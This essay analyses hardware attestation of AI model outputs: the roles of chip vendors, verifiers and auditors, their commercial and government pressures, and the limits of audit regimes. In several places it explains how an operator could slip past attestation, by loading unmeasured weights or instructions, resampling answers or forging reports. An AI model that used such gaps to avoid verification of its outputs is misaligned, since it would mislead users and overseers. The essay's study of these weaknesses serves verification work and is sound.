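# Chip vendors, auditors and certifiers as trust roots for AI reports: what they want and how it changes the signal

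## What does an attestation prove, and whom must its reader still trust?

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party which software it is running. A chip in the computer holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, of the software and settings the computer has loaded. The distant party checks the signature and compares the statement with what it expected. Engineers first used the technique for laptops, phones and servers, and AI companies have begun to apply it to language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user today cannot check that a response came from the model the developer names, and that the text of the response is an unreliable guide to which model wrote it.

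An attestation depends on companies and people as well as cryptography. Someone made the chip and keeps the keys behind it, someone declared which software counts as approved, and someone decided that this software deserved approval. A trust root is a party whose word or key the reader must accept without further proof. Like auditors and credit rating agencies, trust roots have customers, competitors and owners, and economists have long studied how such interests affect published verdicts.

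### From the factory to the customer

Suppose a brokerage runs an AI adviser, and a customer asks it whether to move her savings into a certain fund. The brokerage earns more on some funds than on others. To reassure customers, it has hired an auditor, who examined and approved the adviser's model, code and settings. Together these are the approved pipeline. The auditor is a certifier, meaning any party that inspects something and publishes a verdict on it. The adviser tells the customer that the fund suits her, and its answer comes with an attestation that it came from the approved pipeline.

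The chain behind that attestation begins in the chip maker's factory, where the chip gets its key. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) common architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The manufacturer can generate the key elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, but the key then exists unencrypted somewhere in the factory, and anyone who steals it can later forge attestations. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own key pair and never release the secret key. The weak point is then the handling of the public keys, because an attacker who slips in their own key can get the manufacturer to vouch for it. The manufacturer vouches for a chip's public key by signing it in a certificate, which states that the matching secret key exists only inside the manufacturer's own hardware.

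When the brokerage's server starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software being loaded, a short string that serves as a fingerprint because it changes if even one bit of the software changes. Read-only code in the hardware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and so on up to the program that runs the model. An AI service needs measurements from the graphics processor (GPU) as well as the main processor, because the GPU does most of the model's arithmetic. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for the Canadian company's encrypted AI service, lists measurements of the firmware, the operating system kernel, the program that serves the model, the policy on what may run beside it, and the GPU's own firmware and driver.

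Such a list can omit the model itself. In the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the measured program is a generic loader, which fetches and decrypts the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) after it starts. One loader can then serve many models, but its fingerprint is the same for all of them, so the customer can't tell from it whether the loader loaded the model that the auditor examined or a cheaper one. To rule out a substitution, the brokerage has to include in the measured state a fingerprint of the weights and of the standing instructions it gives the model. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not all deployments do this today.

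The chip now signs the measurements. The signed report also contains a nonce, a random number that the checking party has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. A spare field in the report can tie it to a particular answer. Sokolov fills this field with a hash of the AI system's output and the nonce. He tested the method on an emulated security chip, with a stand-in for the model's fingerprint. A normal run passed. When he changed the fingerprint, the signature remained valid but the measurements no longer matched. A replayed report failed the freshness check, and a forged output presented under a valid report also failed. The emulation demonstrates the protocol but doesn't show how well a real chip guards its key. Cohere instead uses the spare field for an encryption key generated by the protected machine, so that only that machine can read the customer's question.

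The last step is to compare the report with a reference value, a fingerprint that someone has declared approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind for public funding agencies. The reader's side checks that the signature leads back to the chip manufacturer's certificate, that the measurement matches a reference value the reader trusts, and that the nonce is fresh. The verdict can be a yes or no, or a list of facts about the machine. Cohere's client software refuses to connect if the check fails.

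Such services exist but are not yet the norm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none offered hardware-attested inference through its API or attached a hardware-backed certificate to each output. Cohere's documentation describes a certificate with every response, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced it was testing private inference, which builds on the same hardware.

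### The parties behind the signature

*RFC 9334* names each role in this chain. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the attester's key and hardware. The reference value provider supplies the approved fingerprints. The verifier appraises the evidence under a policy that the verifier's owner has written. The relying party acts on the result.

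| Role | Who usually fills it for an AI service | What the reader could wrongly believe if that party were dishonest or careless |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the pipeline, under the control of the firm or its cloud provider | That the approved model wrote the answer, when the measured program had loaded another model or unmeasured instructions |
| Endorser | The manufacturers of the processor and the GPU | That the report came from a protected chip, when someone forged it with a leaked key |
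| Reference value provider | The developer of the software; the chip manufacturer for its own firmware | That the fingerprint belongs to the version the auditor examined, when it belongs to an altered one |
| Verifier | An attestation service of a chip maker or cloud provider, or software on the reader's side | That the machine passed every check, when the verifier skipped some or applied an outdated policy |
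| Relying party | The customer, in practice through an app | That someone acted on the verdict, when the app displayed a badge and ignored failures |
| Certifier (no role in the IETF architecture) | An auditor, an evaluator or the developer itself | That the approved pipeline gives sound advice, when it does not |

The relying party's row matters because somebody has to act on the attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes specifications for security chips, warns that attestations do nothing for security if a system merely logs them where nobody looks. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'" and leave others to define "good". The certifier's judgement enters the chain only when somebody adds the fingerprint of the pipeline the certifier accepted to the list of reference values.

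The six rows may cover fewer than six independent parties, because *RFC 9334* lets one entity hold several roles and real services make use of this. On servers with AMD processors, Cohere's client software runs on the customer's own machine and judges the processor's evidence itself, but it sends the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with reference values. NVIDIA therefore endorses the GPU, supplies those values and appraises the evidence. On servers with Intel processors, a service that Intel operates examines the evidence and issues a signed token, which the client accepts. *RFC 9334* calls this the passport model, because the attester collects a document from an authority and shows it to whoever asks. In both cases, Cohere writes the software that runs inside the protected machine and publishes its expected fingerprints. The Trusted Computing Group sees some protection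 against collusion when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, but notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

How much the reader must trust the reference value provider depends on whether the software is public. If the source code is open and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, the customer or someone she trusts can compute the fingerprint without asking the developer. Cohere's documentation describes its code as open and reproducible, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the company was still planning to open the full serving stack. If the pipeline is closed, the developer provides only the fingerprint. The reader can then confirm that something with this fingerprint is running but, as *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) puts it, has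 to place full trust in the reference value provider for everything else. Even when the source code is open, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the assurance fails if an interested party controls the build, since that party can add functions that are not in the published source.

### Genuine, running, good

The word "attested" on an AI answer can cover up to three claims: that the hardware is genuine, that specific software is running on it, and that this software is good. Readers tend to treat these as a single assurance, and some technical guidance confuses them too. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide, defines attestation as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness, next to a description of hardware that can establish none of these.

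The claim that the hardware is genuine rests on the manufacturer's certificate and is the best supported of the three. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting on verifying AI development, cautions that current implementations give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the brokerage or its cloud provider controls the building that houses the machine. The summary adds that these implementations are typically unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

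The claim about running software is a little weaker than it sounds, because the basic measurements cover only what the machine loaded at the start. Imamura explains that a separate mechanism in the operating system, with its own log and reference values, monitors what happens afterwards. An intruder who gets into the program after launch does not change the launch measurement.

Measurements don't show whether the software is good. A hash identifies a file, whether or not the file contains a backdoor. In November 2026, Miller reports, an attacker ran malicious code inside one attested AI service through a flaw in its serving software, while the hardware worked as designed. At another service, the breached server had been running in a developer's bypass mode, so the protection was not in use. A chip is even less able to detect whether a model's advice is good. Bicakci writes of grant applications: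 "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." It shows that the declared model and scoring rules processed the application, unaltered, and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

So the customer's confidence that the adviser ignores commissions comes from the auditor alone. An audit report describes the system as it was when the auditor saw it, and the attestation links that audit to the answer she receives. According to the FAR.AI summary, a main use of the technique is that a user could learn whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Conversely, the Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit.

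Replacing the chip's attestation with a cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker's keys, but the reader would still have to trust the auditor. Anthropic and its academic partners have built FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a response came from a model the provider had committed to beforehand. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a different approach, puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to process the prompt. It adds that the proof covers an approximation of the model in simpler arithmetic. Even if the proof were exact and took no time to produce, it would establish only which model answered.

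### What the firm gains by binding itself

Economists call the brokerage a sender, who has information and chooses what to report, and the customer a receiver, who reads the report and acts. The customer's prior belief is her estimate, before reading the report, of how likely the fund is to suit her, and her posterior belief is her estimate afterwards. How far a report should change her estimate depends on how the sender chooses what to report. Suppose her prior is 50 per cent, and the adviser recommends every fund that suits the person asking and, by mistake, one in four that do not. In 200 such cases, the adviser would recommend 100 suitable funds and 25 unsuitable ones, so her posterior after a recommendation is 100 in 125, or 80 per cent. If the adviser recommends everything, a recommendation should leave her estimate at 50 per cent.

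If the brokerage announces that it follows the first rule, the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to make, she cannot check it, and the brokerage would say the same if it had switched to the second rule. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender wants roughly what the receiver wants, because the sender then has little reason to mislead. But she has good reason to discount the announcement if commissions give the brokerage different interests from hers.

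The brokerage's own digital signature does not change this. Sokolov says that when an operator's own software produces and signs the records, "the witness is also the suspect", and *FlashProve-Next* raises the same objection to signed receipts from an AI provider. *AEX* (2026), which proposes a way to sign the exchanges between a customer and an AI service, concedes that if the issuer is malicious, the signature proves only that the issuer signed.

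Commitment is the alternative to cheap talk. The sender fixes its reporting rule before it knows what it will have to report, and can't later depart from the rule unnoticed. The rule need not be truthful. It may favour the sender, as a rule that recommends one unsuitable fund in four does, and a receiver who knows the rule can allow for the bias. Attestation matters here because it makes the commitment visible. If the brokerage swaps in a model that favours high commissions, the measurement no longer matches and the customer's software can reject the answer. An honest firm also gains, because customers now have a reason to believe a recommendation they would otherwise have discounted.

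An attestation constrains the firm only within the measured pipeline. The firm can still steer the answer through instructions outside the measurement or by controlling the input. Bicakci's list of threats includes an operator who feeds the model a filtered version of the document. A subtler method is to repeat the question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and Sokolov notes that binding an output to an attested machine does not make it the only output the model could have given. A brokerage that passes the question along could therefore ask ten times and forward the answer it likes best, with a valid attestation attached. Encryption between the customer and the protected machine prevents this if the brokerage can read neither the question nor the answers on the way. Otherwise the approved code has to limit or record the repeats.

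The customer also does not see the rule the firm has bound itself to. She sees that a fingerprint matched, and she relies on other people to tell her what the fingerprint stands for. If the reference value provider adds a new version to the approved list overnight, the firm's answers will still pass the check, even though they follow a different rule. Or suppose a careless auditor reported that the pipeline wrongly recommends one unsuitable fund in four, when it in fact recommends the fund to everyone who asks. Every signature in the chain would still be valid, but the customer would put the fund's chance of being suitable at 80 per cent when the answer should have left her at 50.

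## What do chip vendors decide, and what do they gain from it?

An attestation relies first on the company that made the chip, and much of what that company contributes is judgement. It decides which keys to vouch for, which firmware to approve, when to withdraw approval, what grade to give a machine and which kinds of attack to defend against. In most AI services, Intel or AMD makes these decisions for the main processor and NVIDIA makes them for the GPU. All three market the protection as confidential computing, in which software runs in a sealed part of the machine, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The vendors can sell more of these chips when customers trust this protection.

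### Keys, firmware, revocation and grades

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable identity key into each H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. If NVIDIA certified a key stored on an ordinary laptop, a customer's software would accept attestations from the laptop too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that the arrangement fails if a manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips.

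NVIDIA keeps control over verification after a GPU leaves the factory. It supplies the reference values, appraises the evidence, and runs the service that reports whether it has revoked a certificate. Using another company's verifier doesn't remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can examine a machine with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Intel (2026), Trust Authority checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and if NVIDIA's service is down, it returns an error and no token. A local verifier can check the GPU's evidence instead, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

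NVIDIA's handling of a memory fault shows how a vendor can change what counts as a valid measurement. To avoid needless returns of some H100-generation GPUs, the company introduced a repair that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel so the GPU can keep working. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, so attestation fails under older drivers, as it would if someone had tampered with the chip. NVIDIA declared the change legitimate and told customers to install a driver that accepts it. Until then, they could refer their security teams to NVIDIA's advisory to confirm that a failure was not a breach. There is no reason to doubt this account, but a customer could not have told from the measurements that the change was legitimate, and a vendor that wanted to approve a weakened chip could take the same steps.

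A vendor withdraws an endorsement by revoking a certificate. In a sample result in Intel's documentation, the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference values expire in late 2027, while the GPU's own certificate runs until 31 December 9999. In practice, a GPU certificate with that expiry date ends only if NVIDIA revokes it.

Vendors also decide how to grade a machine's security. Intel's top grade is "UpToDate". Lower grades mark machines that need a different configuration or extra protection in software, machines with outdated firmware, and machines whose approval Intel has revoked. The relying party chooses which grades to accept, but Intel decides which grade a known flaw leads to and when that grade takes effect. Hurst's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a security engineer, records that in 2022 vulnerable Intel machines kept a trusted status for months after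 researchers had published the flaws. Such a delay can be defended because computer makers and cloud companies need time to install a fix, and an immediate downgrade would cut off machines that nobody has attacked. During those months, however, a reader who saw a trusted status could not tell from it that the machine was vulnerable.

NVIDIA's top-level results are less detailed than Intel's. When a machine has several GPUs, Intel's documentation directs customers to a single true-or-false field that summarizes all of them, although the results also include details for each GPU. Both vendors know more about their hardware than a grade can convey.

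### An attack outside the promise

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that in October 2025 researchers forged attestations that passed verification with the status UpToDate. Intel said in its notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it had already placed physical attacks of this type out of scope and that the new work did not change its position. According to the essay, AMD gave the same answer and planned no firmware update.

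The decision about scope also determines the grade. If Intel does not count an attack as a flaw in its product, it has no reason to move a machine below UpToDate because of that attack. Intel's notice covers three recent generations of server processor, and the essay says that no update can repair them. If Intel had counted this attack as a flaw, it would have had to downgrade hardware across its current range with no fix to offer the owners. Neither company has given this as its reason, and Intel had set the limit before these results appeared, but the limit spared both companies a large burden.

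Whether the vendors broke a promise depends on which document a customer read. NVIDIA's introduction to its attestation services has the heading "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is much more careful, listing physical attacks and side channels (leaks through such things as timing) among the dangers the product does not cover. It also excludes compromise of the attestation administrator, a role NVIDIA itself fills when it appraises its own GPUs.

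Outside specialists had set a different limit on the physical attacks these chips should withstand. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, describe a threat model in which the attacker may have physical access to the server and reach its main memory. They exclude only more sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the inside. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the software non-profit OpenMined, went further, writing that even a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. They cited AMD's documentation.

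The difference matters in the paper's own experiment, which tested one of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on prompts that outside evaluators wanted to keep secret from Google. The machine that held the prompts was in Google's cloud. The paper argues that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. After the October results, that argument no longer holds on the affected processors, because an operator prepared to mount a physical attack doesn't need the manufacturer's help.

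For many customers the exclusion matters little. Large cloud companies protect their buildings with guards and biometric locks, and the Ritual essay accepts that a stranger could hardly get in, though an insider might. A bank that fears remote hackers still gets most of what it paid for. The brokerage's customer is worse off, since the party she needs protection from may own the server or rent it from a friendly operator. Intel has published a way for an operator to sign for a machine's physical custody, but then she has to trust the operator.

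### What a dishonest vendor would risk

A vendor that knowingly endorsed a false attestation would put a large business at risk. Hurst cites a December 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC, which found 75 per cent of organisations adopting confidential computing. The Ritual essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google, as saying that a cloud company would not order its staff to steal from customers because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. The same reasoning applies to a chip maker, whose engineers would have to build the deception or at least keep quiet about it. How well this risk deters a vendor depends on how likely the deception is to be discovered.

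Trask and colleagues add a technical reason for confidence. The lowest layers of a processor's software are closed, so customers have to trust what the vendor says about them. But every user of the hardware gets the same version, so an operator can't give one victim a different one. A backdoor in the common version would be on every customer's servers, where any of them might discover it. The argument is stronger against a dishonest operator than against a dishonest vendor, because a vendor signs its own firmware and could in principle sign a second build under the same version number and get an operator to install it on one machine.

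The argument also depends on the signature check working. According to Hurst, Google found in February 2025 that AMD had used an insecure hash to check microcode, the lowest-level instructions a processor loads. Until AMD fixed the flaw, someone in control of a server could load malicious microcode on that server without affecting any others. The episode weakens the claim that this layer is the same for everyone. It also shows that the largest customers have the skill to catch a vendor's mistakes and a reason to look for them.

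Most buyers can't do that. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary and complex, with few public specifications. They had to infer what its parts do by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. It isn't publicly clear even which internal processor performs attestation, because NVIDIA identified one in a conference talk and another in its patents. The researchers judged that this uncertainty doesn't affect security, but they did find problems, which they reported to NVIDIA. The work took a team of specialists months, and a brokerage's customer can't commission that kind of investigation.

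Vendors are more tempted to be lenient towards their own products. An auditor can fail one client and keep the others, but a chip maker that revokes trust in a generation of chips is rejecting products it has sold and may still be selling. Revocation first hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Their servers stop passing checks, their own clients lose service, and they want to know who will pay for replacements. Revoking too late hurts the vendor less, because the harm falls on readers it has never met, who may never learn that an attestation misled them.

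A vendor could occasionally benefit from grading an old generation harshly, since that might push customers towards a new one. The delay in 2022 and the replies of October 2025 fit the more lenient pattern, although neither proves a motive. There is no public evidence of a vendor deliberately endorsing a false attestation. A reader therefore has more reason to worry that a vendor has overlooked or excused a weakness in its hardware than that it has set out to deceive her in particular.

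### Demands from governments

A vendor might obey a government order even if it has every commercial reason to be honest. The Ritual essay discusses national security letters, which let the US government demand records from a company and forbid it to reveal the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay suggests that a letter could compel Intel or AMD to hand over keys, but describes this as speculative. The scenario assumes that vendors keep the root secrets of the chips they ship, which the essay calls almost certain but does not establish. The statutes behind these letters cover only certain customer and transaction records, so a demand for a signing key would probably need another legal power.

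A government could order even a vendor that had kept no secrets to certify a new key that belongs to no chip. Whoever held that key could produce attestations that looked genuine. To read a customer's data as well, the government would need the cooperation of whoever runs the data centre, which is easier to obtain when the vendor and the operator are in the same country.

Governments suspect each other of such arrangements. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Outsiders could not settle the matter by examining the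 chip's firmware, because most of it is closed.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea. A location check wouldn't necessarily weaken attestation and might use it, since a government would want proof that the right chip had answered. But it would add a function that the vendor runs for a government, inside firmware that the chip's owner can't inspect.

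### The unexplained seeds

The best-known suspicion of this kind concerned the mathematics that vendors build on. Many digital signatures use elliptic curves. A signer's public key is a point on a shared curve, and a forger would have to work out the secret number behind that point, which should take impossibly long. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of these curves, including P-256 and P-384. Part of each curve's definition came from hashing an arbitrary starting number, called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation.

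Hashing makes the curve from any one seed unpredictable, but a designer can keep trying seeds until one produces a suitable curve. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a billion, it could have tested seeds until it found a weak curve, then published that seed as if it were the first it had tried. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) notes that the suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) makes clear that the generator relied on different constants.

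The innocent explanation was hard to check. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, reportedly made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could recover the seeds' origin.

Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty for the NIST elliptic curve seeds in October 2026 with help from the company's model Claude. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from the joke. Someone had initialized the generator with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program that reproduced the seeds. The seed for P-256, for example, comes from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

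This origin leaves too little room for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26 possible starting times. If the NSA could also have picked freely among the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time, it would have had 2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30 options, or about a billion. Valsorda allows for 16 candidates because about half of the seeds that would have qualified never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to steer a curve into a hypothetical weak class, but it required about 2^70 options, a trillion times as many as the NSA would have had.

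So the NSA appears to have dealt honestly with these curves, but it could not show this for 26 years. According to Valsorda, the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography, even though most practitioners had never taken it seriously. A chip vendor that approves firmware without publishing its reasons runs the same risk. If a dispute arises years later, the people who made the decision may have left or forgotten their reasons, and outsiders will be unable to tell an honest vendor from a dishonest one.

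### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Even an honestly chosen curve can turn out to be weak. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

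Outsiders have searched for clues in an advisory that the NSA issued a few days earlier. It asks operators of sensitive US systems to record which algorithms they use and to look especially for ones outside its approved lists. Its examples, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda infers from this and other wording, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while P-384 might remain usable for a while longer.

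Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a broader warning after receiving a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older signature and encryption method (remarks collected in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

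Intel's processor attestations use signatures on P-256, and AMD's use P-384. If Valsorda's reading is right, Intel's are in more immediate danger, and if Prince's is right, both are. The joint statement supports neither conclusion. It doesn't mention attestation or say whether the weaknesses would let an attacker forge signatures, and it gives no sign that anyone has forged an attestation or obtained a vendor's key.

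If the findings led to a method for breaking attestation signatures, an attacker could derive a signing key from public information, and the vendor's honesty would offer no protection. A customer who had checked a fresh attestation before the method existed could still rely on what she saw, but someone who opened a stored attestation years later would need other evidence that it dated from before the break. Anthropic and OpenAI would be among the first organisations able to exploit such a flaw, and attestations are meant partly to authenticate their own models' answers. Both companies say that they have restricted access to the findings.

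Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, but chips are harder to change. A new driver can't replace an identity key that NVIDIA burned into a GPU at the factory, and if the old key signs a certificate for a new one, the new key is only as trustworthy as the old signature. If an attestation algorithm proves weak, the chip vendor will have to decide when to stop endorsing chips that customers have already paid for.

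## Who certifies an AI pipeline as approved, and who pays them?

A chip vendor vouches for hardware and firmware, but someone else has to decide whether to approve the AI software running on it, and that is often the company that built the software. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions from places such as Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. If the brokerage in the earlier example had approved its own adviser, an attestation would show its customer only that the brokerage was running software it had approved itself.

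Outsiders are assessing more AI systems than they used to. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise a company lacks, though it remains hard to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to know. The outsiders come from different trades. Audit firms, with a background in accounting and computer security, check whether a company's procedures work as described. Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research test what models can do and whether they misbehave, and government bodies examine some models before release. There is still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

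An audit firm normally charges the company it examines. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, after the credit rating agencies that charge the issuers of the bonds they rate. Philanthropists have paid for much of the independent testing of general-purpose AI, but Tech Policy Press describes their support as unpredictable and insufficient. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when a developer pays them or buys other services from them. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer usually needs the developer's permission to examine anything beyond the public product.

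### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

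The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

Under the accord, the external assessor judges only whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, so the verdict depends on what the company intended. Suppose the brokerage's control is to review one in every hundred of its adviser's answers. An auditor could truthfully report that the reviews take place and that staff correct the errors they find, even if the other 99 answers steer customers towards high-commission funds. The accord does not cover financial advice, but the same problem arises with a weak control against cyberattacks.

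The assessor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing the findings. The signatories still expect the controls and audits to give confidence to customers and the public. A customer could learn that an audit took place but not what it examined or found.

Some of the clearest criticism of the accord has come from companies that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories called for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

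Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). That article's summary states that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms stand to gain from rules that favour established auditors.

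The objection has a basis despite their interest, because the accord requires independence but lets companies define it. Their interest is still a reason to be careful about the remedy. If only accredited audit firms could do the work, developers might lose access to research groups that better understand how models fail. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers.

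### State laws and government testing

Three states have begun to legislate on outside audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, summarises the measures, some of which the group's staff advised on or testified about. The most demanding is SB 315 in Illinois, which requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to undergo an independent audit every year. It also regulates access to the results, their publication and how long they must be kept. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it annually.

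Illinois now requires a developer to have an outside audit, but the developer still arranges it and would normally pay for it. California has gone further in deciding who may act as an auditor. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. How well registration indicates an auditor's competence will depend on the standards. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, so a bill could come before legislators in early 2027.

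These laws would help the brokerage's customer only indirectly. An Illinois audit might give her some confidence in the company that made the underlying model, but the brokerage could still add instructions that favour its own funds. Financial-sector rules can address her problem more directly. According to the survey of middle powers, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates calls for a qualified outsider to review the cybersecurity of financial institutions' AI suppliers every year. Such a review could still miss bad investment advice. Dubai's financial centre has a fuller system, in which the data protection commissioner checks and accredits the bodies that issue certificates.

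The US government also tests models, but by agreement with the companies. In May 2026, according to EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with several leading developers on access to their models before release. In June, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, Newsday (2026) reported. A coalition letter of 9 September, published by ARI (2026), urged the administration to release the still-confidential framework behind the order. At that point, someone told that a model had been reviewed could not look up what the reviewers had examined.

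European regulators are moving towards giving evaluators access to AI systems that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed provisions in a draft EU regulation that would let evaluators inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure. Under the draft, their access would also cover every level that a developer gives its own employees. If the final rules keep these provisions, a developer could not limit the European Commission's evaluators to the product that customers see.

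### Certificates and assurance levels

Many companies that buy software ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on a supplier's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for these reports, has joined with the company AIUC to pair them with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. According to Desai, the joint offering combines the usual examination of controls with technical tests of the agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. The tests address a weakness of a SOC 2 report on its own, since a company can tightly control who may change its software and still run a model that gives bad advice.

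Quarterly testing is frequent by audit standards, but AI companies often change their software faster. If the brokerage updated its pipeline every week, the fingerprint would change about a dozen times between tests. The brokerage could keep running the tested version for three months and put up with known faults. Otherwise someone has to add each new fingerprint to the approved list without waiting for the assessor, and that person would be the real certifier for most of the quarter, even though the brokerage could display the same certificate throughout.

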